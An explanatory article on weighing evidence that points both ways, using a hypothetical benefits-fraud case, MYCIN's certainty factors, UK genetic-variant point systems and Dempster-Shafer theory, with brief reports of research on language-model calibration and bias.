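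The weights were the wrong size. Igoe and colleagues calculated the factor that would scale each model's weights to match the outcomes. A perfect model would score 1. An untrained Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning scored 0.13, so its weights were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored closer to 1, but their weights were still too large, and their probabilities were not significantly more accurate overall than answering 50% every time.

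Training helped, and the factor rose to 0.89 when Igoe and colleagues rewarded the Qwen3 model with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster does best by stating its true probability. Another version of the model made the best forecasts of all but had a factor of only 0.41, so an agency can't infer from accurate verdicts that the individual weights are right. The agency should also test pairs of results. A supporting and a refuting result should together weigh the sum of their separate weights, but for the untrained model the discrepancy was 7.5 decibans, more than the whole weight of the employer's letter.

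### Evidence from an unreliable source

The payslip is a photograph, and it might be forged or belong to somebody else. An investigator who distrusts it should give it a smaller weight rather than leave it out.

Suppose there is a probability *e* that the item is uninformative, meaning that it has no connection with the claimant's real circumstances. An uninformative item would appear with probability *q* whether or not the claimant hid income. The likelihood ratio is then

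[(1 − e)a + eq] / [(1 − e)b + eq]

For the payslip, *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.5. If *e* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.3, the top line is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10 and the bottom line is 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46. The ratio moves from 1/10 to about 1/4.6, or from −10 decibans to −6.6. The claimant's probability of guilt rises from 15% to 28%. If the program had dropped the payslip, the probability would have risen to 64%.

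The formula adds the same amount, *eq*, to both lines, which pulls the ratio towards 1 but never past it. This kind of doubt can therefore weaken counter-evidence but can't turn it into support. The weight becomes zero only when *e* reaches 1. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* describes the same range, from a source that always tells the truth to one that answers at random and should leave confidence unchanged.

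Forgery is different because dishonest claimants have more reason to do it. If a fifth of the dishonest claimants without a genuine payslip forged one, 24% of dishonest claimants would have a payslip instead of 5%. The ratio would be 0.24/0.50, or about 1/2. The payslip would be worthless as evidence only if almost half of those without a genuine one forged it. An investigator who dismisses a payslip as a possible forgery is assuming a rate like that, and should have some evidence for it.

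Evidence against the claimant needs the same treatment. D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, shows that unreliable reporting limits the weight of any finding. His "lie factor" is the probability that a source reports something when it is false, divided by the probability that it reports it when it is true. The finding's likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the lie factor. If the tax database always shows real wages but also credits a stranger's wages to one in 100 people who earned nothing, the likelihood ratio of a tax match can't exceed 100 (20 decibans), however strongly real wages would count against the claimant.

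Language models sometimes ignore evidence that they should only discount, and whose evidence they ignore can depend on how the source is described. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, had OpenAI and Anthropic models guess which of two urns a chip came from. One clue was a report from another participant, whose reliability the models had to estimate. An estimate of 50% gives the report zero weight. In the most extreme configuration, the model gave zero weight to the reports of 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When models did assess the reporter, they trusted reporters described as Black slightly more, so an audit of those scores alone would have missed the problem.

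Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the rate of zero weights, but feedback worked. Arnold and colleagues scored the models over twelve rounds and told them after each one whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black-described and white-described reporters was below 0.02 in four of five configurations. A benefits agency could give its program the same kind of feedback on payslips and letters by checking some of them with the employer.

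### Scoring rules that go wrong

Many scoring programs add points for suspicious findings but never subtract points for other findings. In the benefits case, this mistake turns 15% into 90%. Wu describes a system in use that reads several sources and adds up the weights of those that support an answer. Sources that give a different answer, or none, add zero. Suppose an answer has a 20% prior probability of being right, and each source supports it 90% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. The answer's probability is then 39% if two out of three sources support it and about 0.1% if two out of six do, but the system gives both the same score.

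Wu notes that fraud engines that sum points have this fault whenever they run every check on every case, because a check that doesn't fire is then also evidence. Noisy-OR, a popular alternative, doesn't fix the fault. It treats each supporting source as a separate possible cause of the conclusion, so it can't represent a source that counts against the conclusion.

A theorem of Turing's makes the fault easy to detect. Among people for whom a hypothesis is false, the average likelihood ratio in its favour must be exactly 1. For the tax match, the average among honest claimants is 0.03 × 20 plus 0.97 × 0.41, which comes to 1. If the program scores the lack of a match as zero decibans, the average rises to 1.57. If it scores none of the four findings below zero, and the findings are independent, it multiplies an honest claimant's odds of guilt by about 5 on average. An auditor needs only a sample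 of claimants known to be honest to run this check.

Other programs report the share of documents that support the verdict as if it were their confidence in it. Two of the claimant's four items support guilt, so such a program would report 50%. It would also report 50% if the payslip and the letter were replaced by two vague remarks from neighbours, each with a ratio of 4/5. The correct figures are 15% with the payslip and letter and 85% with the remarks. Repeated evidence also inflates the share. If the program saved six more bank pages showing the same deposits, the figure would rise to 80%.

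A fixed penalty for contradiction at least lowers the probability. If the program halves the odds for each contrary item, two such items give 69% for both the claimant with the documents and the one with the neighbours' remarks, which is much too high for one and too low for the other. Deducting a fixed number of percentage points is worse because the same deduction represents different amounts of evidence. A drop from 90% to 70% corresponds to a ratio of about 1/4, and a drop from 21% to 1% to a ratio of about 1/26. From 15%, a drop of 20 points is impossible. Good makes the same objection to measuring evidence by the change in probability.

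### When one item should decide the case

A program could also go to the other extreme and clear anyone with a single contrary item. If the claimant had the payslip but no letter from the employer, and the program had not looked for one, the net score would be +9 and the probability of guilt about 47%, but a program with this veto would report zero. Dishonest claimants would also know exactly which document to forge.

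A veto is right when the finding is impossible under the hypothesis. In that case *a* is zero, so the likelihood ratio is also zero, and no other evidence can make the hypothesis probable again. D'Agostini calls such a hypothesis falsified. If the agency's own accounts show that it paid this person nothing in the period, the person cannot have hidden income while receiving benefits, and the tax match and the deposits no longer matter.

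But a finding that would rule out the hypothesis may have been recorded wrongly. Suppose no dishonest claimant could have a genuine payslip of this kind, so *a* is zero, but the photograph is as unreliable as before. The ratio is then 0.06/0.46, or about 1/7.7, which is −9 decibans. This is slightly weaker evidence than the original payslip was when nobody doubted it. A program should therefore reserve its vetoes for findings that are incompatible with the hypothesis and practically certain to be correct, and give all other counter-evidence a negative weight that matches its strength.

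## Combining evidence that points both ways

When the findings are independent and every weight is correct, a program only has to add the weights to the prior. Designers have often departed from this sum. Some did so by getting the arithmetic wrong, as in the medical program MYCIN. Others, including the British laboratories that classify genetic variants, do so on purpose because they distrust a verdict with evidence against it.

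### MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN, the 1970s expert system, diagnosed meningitis and blood infections using several hundred if-then rules its designers had collected from doctors. Almost every rule had a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that showed how much the rule should raise or lower belief in a conclusion. For each hypothesis, MYCIN kept separate running totals for belief and disbelief. Two supporting factors A and B gave a belief of A + B(1 − A), so each new supporting rule closed part of the remaining gap to 1. The overall certainty factor was belief minus disbelief.

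Buchanan and Shortliffe, in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, describe a problem in MYCIN, where one contrary rule could defeat any number of supporting ones. Eight or nine supporting rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 bring belief to about 0.999. If a contrary rule with a factor of 0.8 then applies, the result is 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199. MYCIN treated anything below 0.2 as too weak to pursue, mainly to save time and spare the doctor needless questions. More supporting rules wouldn't help, because belief can't exceed 1, so subtracting 0.8 never leaves more than 0.2.

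In about 1977, the designers adopted a new rule for factors with opposite signs, which their colleague Bill van Melle had worked out:

(A + B) / (1 − min(|A|, |B|))

For 0.999 and −0.8, this gives 0.199/0.2, or 0.995. Evenly matched factors still nearly cancel. For example, 0.55 and −0.5 give 0.1.

The other reason for the change was that storing both totals took extra computing resources. The old method needed both to keep the order of the evidence from affecting the result. With the new rule, the order doesn't matter, so MYCIN could store just the current certainty factor. Its conclusions improved, but it no longer kept a record of how much the evidence conflicted. A factor of 0.1 could now come from one weak rule or from two much stronger rules that nearly cancelled each other out.

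The new rule is Bayes' rule on a different scale. In Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model*, a positive factor C corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − C), and a negative one to a ratio of 1 + C. A factor of 0.999 therefore gives a ratio of 1,000, and a factor of −0.8 gives a ratio of 1/5. Multiplying the two ratios gives 200, which converts back to a factor of 1 − 1/200 = 0.995.

This works for any pair of factors. Let L be the supporting ratio and M the contrary one, and suppose L × M is above 1. Then A = 1 − 1/L and B = M − 1. B is smaller in absolute value, so the formula's denominator is 1 − (1 − M) = M. The numerator is M − 1/L. Dividing gives 1 − 1/(LM), which is the certainty factor for the product of the ratios.

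In decibans, the correct sum is 30 − 7 = +23. The old result of 0.199 corresponds to a ratio of only 1.25, or +1. The subtraction had reduced the support by 29 decibans because of a finding worth 7, the same as the employer's letter in the benefits case.

Certainty factors had another weakness that no combining rule could fix. According to Buchanan and Shortliffe, a factor of 0.2 could mean a weak but well-established link, or that the doctor who wrote the rule was only 20% sure of it. Some factors also included the harm a mistake could do. The rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often causes fatal infections, so that doctors would consider treating it. MYCIN performed very well anyway. But if two such numbers conflict, nobody can tell from them whether one of the rules is unreliable. A benefits agency should keep separate numbers for the strength of a finding, the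 reliability of its source and the harm a wrong verdict would do.

### A point system for genetic variants

Medical laboratories face the same problem when a DNA test finds an unusual variant in a patient's gene and they must decide whether it causes disease. They classify the variant as pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain, likely benign or benign. Mistakes in either direction are serious. A patient might have healthy breasts or ovaries removed because the laboratory mistook a harmless variant in a cancer gene for a harmful one. If the laboratory calls a harmful variant uncertain, the patient may miss a suitable cancer drug, and relatives can't get tested to see if they share the risk. Much of the scoring is now automated because, as *A methodological framework for real-world performance studies of clinical variant classification platforms* (2026) explains, one case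 can involve thousands of variants.

Laboratories in many countries use a framework that the American College of Medical Genetics published in 2015. In *Combining evidence for and against pathogenicity for variants in cancer susceptibility genes*, Garrett, Durkie and colleagues (2020) set out how to add up the framework's evidence in points. They wrote for CanVIG-UK, a network of specialists from the 25 diagnostic laboratories and genetics services of the UK and Ireland.

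Evidence of harm scores +8 if it is very strong, +4 if strong, +2 if moderate and +1 if merely supporting. Evidence of harmlessness scores −4 if strong and −1 if supporting. Each point multiplies the odds by 2.08, which is 3.2 decibans, so +8 is a likelihood ratio of about 350 and −4 is about 1/19. The prior probability is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. For a net score of *n*, the probability that the variant is harmful is therefore

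2.08ⁿ / (2.08ⁿ + 9)

| Net score | Class | Probability that the variant is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Pathogenic | Over 99% |
| 6 to 9 | Likely pathogenic | 90% to 99% |
| 0 to 5 | Uncertain | 10% to 81% |
| −1 to −5 | Likely benign | 0.3% to 5% |
| −6 or less | Benign | About 0.1% or less |

The benefits case also has a 10% prior. Its four findings add up to about 0.6 points on this scale, so a laboratory would call the claimant's guilt uncertain.

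The thresholds are valid only for that prior. Suppose a laboratory finds a variant while testing for something else, and only 1% of such variants are harmful. A score of 6 then gives a 45% probability that the variant is harmful, and it takes 10 points to pass 90%.

Converting the 2015 framework to points exposed two mistakes in its hand-written combinations. Two strong items made a variant "pathogenic", although they score only 8 points, or 97.5%. One very strong and one moderate item made it only "likely pathogenic", although they score 10 points, or 99.4%. Garrett and colleagues moved each combination to the class that fits its score. When *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* (2026) rescored 6,606 variants with a similar point system, 299 (4.5%) changed class, including 43 that went from "pathogenic" to "uncertain".

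### Three ways to classify a conflicted variant

Under the 2015 framework, any variant with evidence on both sides was classified as uncertain. Garrett and colleagues considered keeping that rule, using the net score regardless of conflict, or using the net score with limits. After trying all three on example variants, the group agreed on the net score with limits. A conflicted variant can leave the uncertain class only if a single item contradicts the verdict and that item is worth no more than one point. Even then, it can only be classified as "likely pathogenic" or "likely benign".

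The evidence, net scores and final classes in this table are CanVIG-UK's own examples. The probabilities follow from the formula.

| Evidence | Net score | Probability of harm | Class by net score alone | Class with CanVIG-UK's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +8 +4 −1 | 11 | 99.7% | Pathogenic | Likely pathogenic |
| +8 +4 −1 −1 | 10 | 99.4% | Pathogenic | Uncertain |
| +8 +4 −4 | 8 | 97.5% | Likely pathogenic | Uncertain |
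| +4 +4 −1 | 7 | 95% | Likely pathogenic | Likely pathogenic |
| +4 +4 +1 −1 −1 | 7 | 95% | Likely pathogenic | Uncertain |
| +1 −4 | −3 | 1.2% | Likely benign | Likely benign |
| +1 +1 −4 −4 | −6 | 0.1% | Benign | Uncertain |

The limits discard a lot of information. A variant with +8, +4 and two contrary points is 99.4% likely to be harmful but still counts as uncertain. Another variant with +4, +2 and nothing against it is 90% likely to be harmful and counts as likely pathogenic. A doctor who sees only the classes will think the second variant is more likely to be harmful.

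The limits also mean that a small change in evidence can have a large effect. Adding a second contrary point to +8 +4 −1 lowers the probability by 0.3 percentage points but can take away the patient's access to treatment. *Evaluating the use of paralogous protein domains to increase data availability* (2023) objects to such threshold effects in variant classification generally, and recommends multiplying likelihood ratios with a prior instead.

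The row with +1 and −4 is odd for a different reason. CanVIG-UK otherwise requires at least two items that agree before a variant can leave the uncertain class, so a variant with −4 alone stays uncertain. But if the table is read literally, adding +1 for evidence of harm moves that variant to "likely benign".

### Does conflict reveal an error?

Garrett and colleagues accept that the net score would be the right basis if all the evidence were "guaranteed to be wholly correct". But laboratory results and published reports are sometimes wrong. Items can disagree by chance even when all are correct, but a disagreement can also be a sign that one is wrong, or that the variant raises the risk of disease only moderately and so is neither harmful nor harmless in the usual sense. Garrett and colleagues also point to the disruption caused when a laboratory withdraws a "pathogenic" result after several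 healthy relatives have had surgery.

Some evidence supports the possibility of a moderate risk. *Integrating enriched case data from national laboratory testing with population-based case-control analyses* (2026) compared how often variants occur in people with and without breast cancer. Of 120 variants that a public database listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, the comparison gave evidence that 24 were harmless, and this evidence was strong or very strong for 14 of them. One of the 24 was already known to carry a reduced risk, and four more showed signs of it. A program that considers only "harmful" and "harmless" will misjudge such variants however it combines the evidence. A program that checks benefit claims and considers only "hid income" and "honest" has the same problem with a claimant who misread the form and left out a few days' pay.

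The argument from error is weaker, at least for contrary items worth one point. An item with the required ratio of 1/2.08 might turn up for 24% of harmful variants and 50% of harmless ones without anybody having made a mistake. At those rates, if a laboratory runs two independent checks of this kind on a harmful variant, both will produce contrary evidence 6% of the time. If it runs six, the most that CanVIG-UK's rules allow for some types of variant, at least two will do so 44% of the time. The limit on contrary items therefore penalises laboratories that run more checks.

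#### Modelling the error instead

A program can adjust each weight for the risk of error, as with the photographed payslip earlier. Suppose a very strong item of evidence turns up for 70% of harmful variants and 0.2% of harmless ones, a ratio of 350. If laboratories also record it by mistake for another 1% of harmless variants, the ratio falls to 0.70/0.012, or about 58, and the item is worth 5.6 points instead of 8. For the variant with +8 +4 −1 −1, this lowers the probability of harm from 99.4% to about 97%, which is "likely pathogenic". That seems more sensible than either "pathogenic" or "uncertain".

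The same correction applies to variants without conflicting evidence. A variant with +8 and +2 also scores 10, and its probability also falls to 97%. The chance that its very strong item is a mistake is about 3%, the same as for the conflicted variant. Yet CanVIG-UK's rules classify it as pathogenic and the conflicted variant as uncertain. Laboratories concerned about errors in their strongest evidence should consider them in every case that relies on that evidence.

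CanVIG-UK's requirement of at least two items of evidence is easier to justify after the correction. A variant whose only evidence is one item worth +8 has a 97.5% probability of being harmful before the correction, but only 87% after it. That is below the 90% needed for "likely pathogenic", so it is right to keep the variant classified as uncertain.

An item becomes more suspect when other evidence contradicts it. The payslip had a 20% chance of being uninformative before anyone considered the other evidence. The tax match, the deposits and the letter together put the probability of guilt at 64%, which raises that chance to 26%. If they had put the probability of guilt at 99%, the chance that the payslip is uninformative would have risen to 58%. An agency could use such figures to decide which document to check with its source first.

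If errors in different items are independent, multiplying the corrected ratios already accounts for every combination of sound and faulty items. Penalising the verdict again because the items conflict would therefore count the same doubt twice.

Errors are not always independent, though. A swapped blood sample can spoil several results at once, and a mistyped tax number can bring a stranger's wages and bank account into the same file. In these cases, conflicting evidence is a warning of a mix-up, which the program will miss if it only corrects the weight of each item separately. It should treat the mix-up as a separate hypothesis with its own prior, so that contradictory documents can raise the probability of a mix-up.

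This requires error rates, which many laboratories and agencies don't have. Some researchers do build such models. *Bayesian Integration of Tumor Mutational Signatures and Somatic Features Refines Pathogenicity Assessment* (2026) converts several kinds of tumour data into calibrated likelihood ratios and reports a continuous probability, which largely agreed with how outside laboratories later reclassified the variants. CanVIG-UK's limits are much easier to apply and may be a reasonable stopgap where nobody has measured the errors. But the group chose them by consensus, without counting how many variants each method misclassifies, so there is no direct evidence that they work better than the net score.

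An agency that wants such a limit should apply it to the action without changing the probability. It could refuse to stop anyone's payments automatically while strong counter-evidence is in the file, and still tell the official that the estimate is 97% instead of hiding that figure behind the label "uncertain".

### Counting the same evidence twice

MYCIN's later rule, like adding decibans, agrees with Bayes' rule only if the findings are independent. In Heckerman's example, radio, television and newspapers all report that thousands have died in the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Together the reports are strong evidence if the reporters worked separately, but they are worth little more than one report if all of them relied on the same telephone interview. MYCIN's rule gives the same total either way.

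Splitting one rule into several can cause the same problem. MYCIN's designers split any rule of the form "if A or B or C, conclude D" into three rules. If each rule has a factor of 0.5, together they give D a factor of 0.875 when A, B and C all hold. The doctor who supplied the original rule might have meant 0.5 no matter how many of the conditions held.

CanVIG-UK deals with this by listing pairs of evidence that laboratories may or may not count together. These are some of them:

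| Pair | Count both? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| The variant disables the gene; software predicts damage | No | The software often takes the type of variant into account already |
| A known harmful variant causes the same protein change; another causes a different change at the same position | No | The evidence overlaps, so only the stronger item counts |
| The patient has another genetic cause in the same gene; or in a different gene | No | Both are alternative explanations of the illness |
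| A laboratory test shows damage to the protein; software predicts damage | Yes | For tests of how cells process the gene's message, the prediction is already part of the test evidence |
| The variant is more common in patients than in other people; it is absent from population data | Yes | Each item must use different population data |

The pair about other genetic causes is evidence of harmlessness, so the list also protects against inflated counter-evidence. The condition on population data is the most useful for other fields because it concerns where the numbers came from. A benefits program might receive the same wage figure from a tax database, a credit agency and a commercial data broker. If the credit agency and the broker both copied the tax database, the program should count all three as one finding.

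Dropping the weaker item is often too crude, since two overlapping findings can still tell more than one. The exact method is to weigh each new finding in the light of those already counted:

likelihood ratio of the second finding = P(second | first, hypothesis true) / P(second | first, hypothesis false)

For a copy of the first finding, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the copy adds nothing. An independent finding keeps its full weight. Most pairs are somewhere in between, but some findings carry more weight together than the sum of their separate weights.

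The payslip and the tax match are such a pair. The previous calculation assumed that 50% of honest claimants have a payslip from outside the claim period. The share should be higher among honest claimants with a tax match, since most of them did have a job at another time that year. Suppose the share is 90% for them and still 5% for dishonest claimants. The payslip then has a ratio of 1/18 instead of 1/10, and the claimant's probability of guilt falls from 15% to 9%.

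The payslip and the employer's letter overlap in the opposite way. They come from the same employer and concern the same job, so a claimant who has one can probably get the other. Suppose that, among claimants who have the payslip, 60% of the honest ones and 40% of the dishonest ones also have the letter. The letter's ratio is then 2/3 instead of 1/5, and the probability of guilt rises to 25%. Assuming independence had made the payslip look too weak and the letter too strong. These two errors partly cancelled here, but they may not in other cases.

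Heckerman gives an example similar to the payslip. Mr Holmes hears from a neighbour that his burglar alarm is ringing, and then a radio newscast reports an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. The newscast makes it more certain that the alarm rang but less likely that there was a burglary. MYCIN's method can't represent this with separate rules for "newscast suggests earthquake", "earthquake suggests alarm" and "alarm suggests burglary", because the newscast would then increase the belief in a burglary. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary doesn't help, because it would lower the probability of a burglary even if no alarm had rung.

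Ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024 combinations, too many to write a separate rule for each. Heckerman recommends a belief network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The designers supply the probability of each effect given its direct causes, and the program calculates the other probabilities. In the benefits case, "had a job before the claim" would have arrows to the tax match, the payslip and the letter, and "hid income" would have arrows to the tax match and the deposits. If the payslip shows an earlier job, that job is an innocent explanation for the tax match, so the network gives the match less weight but leaves the weight of the deposits unchanged.

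This also suits experts. According to Heckerman, doctors find it easier to estimate how often a disease causes a symptom than how strongly the symptom suggests the disease. A fraud investigator could similarly estimate how often an earlier job leads to a tax match. The hard part is drawing the right arrows, because the program will still double-count evidence if the designers miss a common source.

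### The rules in the UK now

In the UK's general guidelines, *ACGS Best Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification in Rare Disease 2024*, Durkie, Cassidy and colleagues (2024) keep the point system, its class thresholds and the two-item minimum, and add a score of −2 for moderate evidence of harmlessness. They consider "uncertain" a reasonable class for a conflicted variant when the two sides are equally strong. For other conflicts and for double counting, they refer laboratories to CanVIG-UK's paper. The group has since expanded its list of pairs into a grid that covers every combination of evidence. In a November 2025 survey reported by Garrett, Allen and colleagues (2026) in *Cancer Variant Interpretation Group UK (CanVIG-UK)*, 61% of those who answered the question consulted the group's general recommendations at least weekly.

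Under the guidelines, a variant's absence from population databases normally scores +2, but laboratories should leave these points out if all the other evidence suggests that the variant is benign and the points would make the result uncertain. Garrett and colleagues' reason is that harmless variants can be rare too. If so, rarity should carry less weight in every case. As the rule stands, laboratories count rarity as evidence of harm except when it is the only obstacle to finding a variant harmless. A benefits agency would be doing the same thing if it ignored payslips in a claimant's favour whenever all the other evidence pointed to guilt.

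For some genes, UK laboratories now follow expert panels set up by ClinGen, an American programme. *A quantitative, Bayesian-informed approach to gene-specific variant classification* (2025) gives one panel's rules for TP53, a gene whose harmful variants cause a high risk of several cancers. The panel adds up all the points and sets no general limit on contrary items. It moved the threshold for "likely benign" from −1 to −2, with an exception for some variants that score −1. Its threshold for "benign" is −7, rather than the −6 in the UK's general guidelines. In a pilot of 43 variants, 40 received a class other than "uncertain".

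The panel also handles some overlaps more flexibly than CanVIG-UK did in 2020. Laboratories may count both a known harmful variant with the same protein change and one with a different change at the same position, up to a combined 4 points. If they are worth 2 points and 1 point, the total is 3, whereas under CanVIG-UK's rule it would be 2. For other overlaps, the panel looks at individual patients. For instance, a patient whose variant is new in the family counts towards the evidence from new mutations and can't also count as another case of the disease.

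In *TP53* (2026), Garrett, Allen and colleagues adopt the panel's recommendations for the UK and tell laboratories to defer to the panel on how to combine evidence. CanVIG-UK's *MMR* (2025) likewise adopts a ClinGen panel's recommendations for four genes linked to bowel cancer. The next version of the international standards also uses points. Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues tested a draft of it in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*. Until that version is released, a variant with +8 +4 −1 −1 appears to be pathogenic if it is in TP53 but uncertain if it is in a gene to which CanVIG-UK's 2020 limits still apply.

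## Telling conflict from missing evidence, and choosing which cases a person must see

In the benefits case, the file holds 19 decibans of evidence against the claimant and 17 in the claimant's favour. The net score of +2 raises the probability of hidden income only from 10% to about 15%. A second claimant, whose file is empty because nobody has searched, stays at 10%. A third, whose file contains only a neighbour's vague remark worth +2 decibans, also ends up at about 15%.

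Somebody should check the first person's documents, since a fault in one of them could decide the case, and look for documents for the other two. An official who sees only the three percentages can't tell which case needs which step.

The percentages also differ in how much they might change. If the payslip turned out to be worthless as evidence, the first claimant's probability of guilt would rise to 64%, while the third claimant's would fall only to 10% if the remark turned out to be worthless.

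A program can distinguish files with conflicting evidence from files with little evidence by reporting the total evidence for and the total against next to the net score. The smaller total measures the conflict, and the sum of the two measures how much evidence there is.

| File | Decibans for guilt | Decibans against guilt | Net score | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four findings | 19 | 17 | +2 | 15% |
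| One vague remark | 2 | 0 | +2 | 15% |
| Nobody searched | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Proper searches found nothing | 6 | 10 | −4 | 4% |

Of the last two files, which may look identical on an official's screen, only the unsearched one is a case of missing evidence.

### The "uncertain" class in genetics

Medical laboratories have the same difficulty with genetic variants they classify as uncertain, because some have strong evidence on both sides and others have hardly any evidence. About a third of reports from tests that cover many genes include at least one uncertain variant, according to *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026).

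Some laboratories therefore split the class into low, middle and high. *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS* (Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues, 2025) describes four that have done so for years. Their middle subclass includes both variants with equal but conflicting evidence and variants with no evidence at all. The split sorts variants by how likely they are to be harmful, so it doesn't separate conflicting evidence from missing evidence.

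The draft of the next international standards also uses points to define three such subclasses. In the pilot that Biesecker and colleagues presented in March 2026, laboratory staff classified 30 variants from evidence that the organisers supplied. One variant had conflicting data with a net score of 0. Of its 26 classifications, 25 were the low subclass, as the organisers expected, and one was likely benign.

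Only about four of the curators (15.4%) disagreed with the class that the evidence led to. Two other variants also scored 0, for different reasons, and 12.5% and 3.4% of curators disagreed with their classes. These differences are too small to show that the curators disagreed because the evidence conflicted. Biesecker and colleagues found much more disagreement with two "likely benign" results that each rested on a single negative point, with 42.3% of curators objecting to each.

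The choice of subclass may matter more than the disagreement. Mighton and colleagues suggest that laboratories consider moving variants in the low subclass to a supplement of the report, or leaving them out when the test is unlikely to find a cause. Experience so far supports this. Bennett and colleagues tracked about 151,000 variants, and none that started in the low subclass was later reclassified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

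But these laboratories put evenly conflicted variants in the middle subclass, while the draft puts a score of 0 in the low one. A variant with +4 and −4 could therefore end up in a group that laboratories have learned to ignore. If the −4 then proved to be a mistake, the variant would score +4 and belong in the high subclass. Mighton and colleagues ask laboratories to track what happens to each subclass under the new standards. Laboratories should track conflicted variants separately, because otherwise their results will be hard to see among those of the many variants with little evidence.

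There is still time to change this. According to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News*, a third phase of the pilot began on 14 July 2026. The standards were still a draft at that point, and ClinGen warns users that the pilot's calculator is not for clinical use.

### A record that keeps both directions

A laboratory can recover the conflict later if it stores the direction and score of each line of evidence. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft format for recording classifications under the new standards, labels each line "supports", "disputes" or "neutral" and gives it a score. A program could then add up the supporting and disputing scores separately.

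To measure conflict, though, the program would have to start from the lowest lines of evidence, before opposing scores cancel out. The format arranges the lines in levels, so that observations of individual patients feed into a broader line for human observations, which feeds into the overall statement. At each level, the program adds the scores from the level below and limits the sum to a set maximum. Two lines scoring +4 and −4 give their parent line a score of 0, and the overall statement has only one score and one direction.

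ClinGen warns that the format may still change significantly. One open question is whether to store a calculated score separately from a score that a person has edited. Storing both would be safer, because otherwise someone could change an inconvenient −4 to zero and nobody reading the record would know.

A benefits agency could use the same three labels, along with the weight of each finding in decibans and the record of searches described earlier. It should reserve "neutral" for uninformative findings. If officials also use that label for documents nobody has looked for, the agency will again confuse conflict, irrelevance and missing evidence.

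### Dempster-Shafer theory

Some researchers have looked for ways to calculate belief that keep conflict and ignorance separate from the start. The best known is Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book. Gordon and Shortliffe proposed replacing MYCIN's certainty factors with it in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*.

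In this theory, a source can support a hypothesis to some degree and leave the rest undecided, rather than assigning it to the opposite hypothesis. Suppose one source supports "this claimant hid income" to degree 0.9 and leaves 0.1 undecided. We can picture this source as having a 90% chance of being sound, in which case the claimant hid income, and a 10% chance of being uninformative. A second source supports "honest" to degree 0.8 and leaves 0.2 undecided.

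To combine them, the program multiplies each part of the first source by each part of the second:

| | Second source: honest (0.8) | Second source: undecided (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **First source: hid income (0.9)** | Contradiction: 0.72 | Hid income: 0.18 |
| **First source: undecided (0.1)** | Honest: 0.08 | Undecided: 0.02 |

The 0.72 is the degree of conflict, the number assigned to the impossible case in which both sources are sound and the claimant is both guilty and honest. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other three numbers by the remaining 0.28 so that they add up to 1 again. Ronald Yager's 1987 rule instead moves the 0.72 to "undecided".

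| Rule | Hid income | Honest | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Yager | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.74 |

The theory also gives each hypothesis a range. The lower end is the belief in it, and the upper end is 1 minus the belief in its opposite. For hidden income, the range is 0.64 to 0.71 under Dempster's rule and 0.18 to 0.92 under Yager's.

Gordon and Shortliffe preferred Dempster's rule to MYCIN's because equal evidence on both sides should not give the same result as no evidence. MYCIN's certainty factor is 0 in both cases. If one source supports a hypothesis to the degree *s* and another opposes it to the same degree, Dempster's rule gives *s*/(1 + *s*) to each side and leaves the rest undecided. When *s* is 0.8, each side gets 0.44 and the undecided amount is 0.11, whereas with no evidence the undecided amount is 1.

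However, Dempster's rule leaves less undecided as the conflicting evidence gets stronger. With only two hypotheses, support of *s* is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *s*), as with a positive certainty factor. In the benefits case, the evidence for guilt has a combined ratio of 80, or support of 0.9875, and the evidence against guilt has a ratio of 1/50, or support of 0.98 for honesty. Dempster's rule then gives 0.61 for guilt, 0.38 for honesty and less than 0.01 undecided. These figures look like they came from a thorough and fairly conclusive investigation, although the degree of conflict was 0.97. A program that uses the rule should also report the degree of conflict.

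The 0.61 also leaves out the prior, so it is not the probability of guilt. An agency that wants a probability can include the prior as one more source, assigning 0.1 to guilt, 0.9 to honesty and nothing to "undecided". Dempster's rule then gives a 15% probability of guilt, the same as Bayes' rule.

Yager's rule makes the conflict much easier to see, but the order of the evidence can affect the result. Suppose a third source also supports guilt to the degree 0.9. If the program combines the two accusing sources, then adds the contrary one, belief in guilt is 0.20. If it adds the contrary source second and the other accusing source last, belief in guilt is 0.85. The program can avoid this by multiplying all the sources together before moving any conflict to "undecided", which gives 0.20 in any order.

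#### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist, published an objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. In his example, two equally reliable doctors examine a patient. One assigns a belief of 0.99 to a brain tumour and 0.01 to meningitis. The other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to meningitis. Dempster's rule concludes that the patient certainly has meningitis, which both doctors considered very unlikely.

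Defenders of the rule reply that the problem is the doctors' numbers. The first doctor ruled out concussion by giving it exactly zero, and the second ruled out a tumour the same way. If both are right, meningitis is the only diagnosis left. Bayes' rule would give the same answer if the doctors' numbers were likelihoods.

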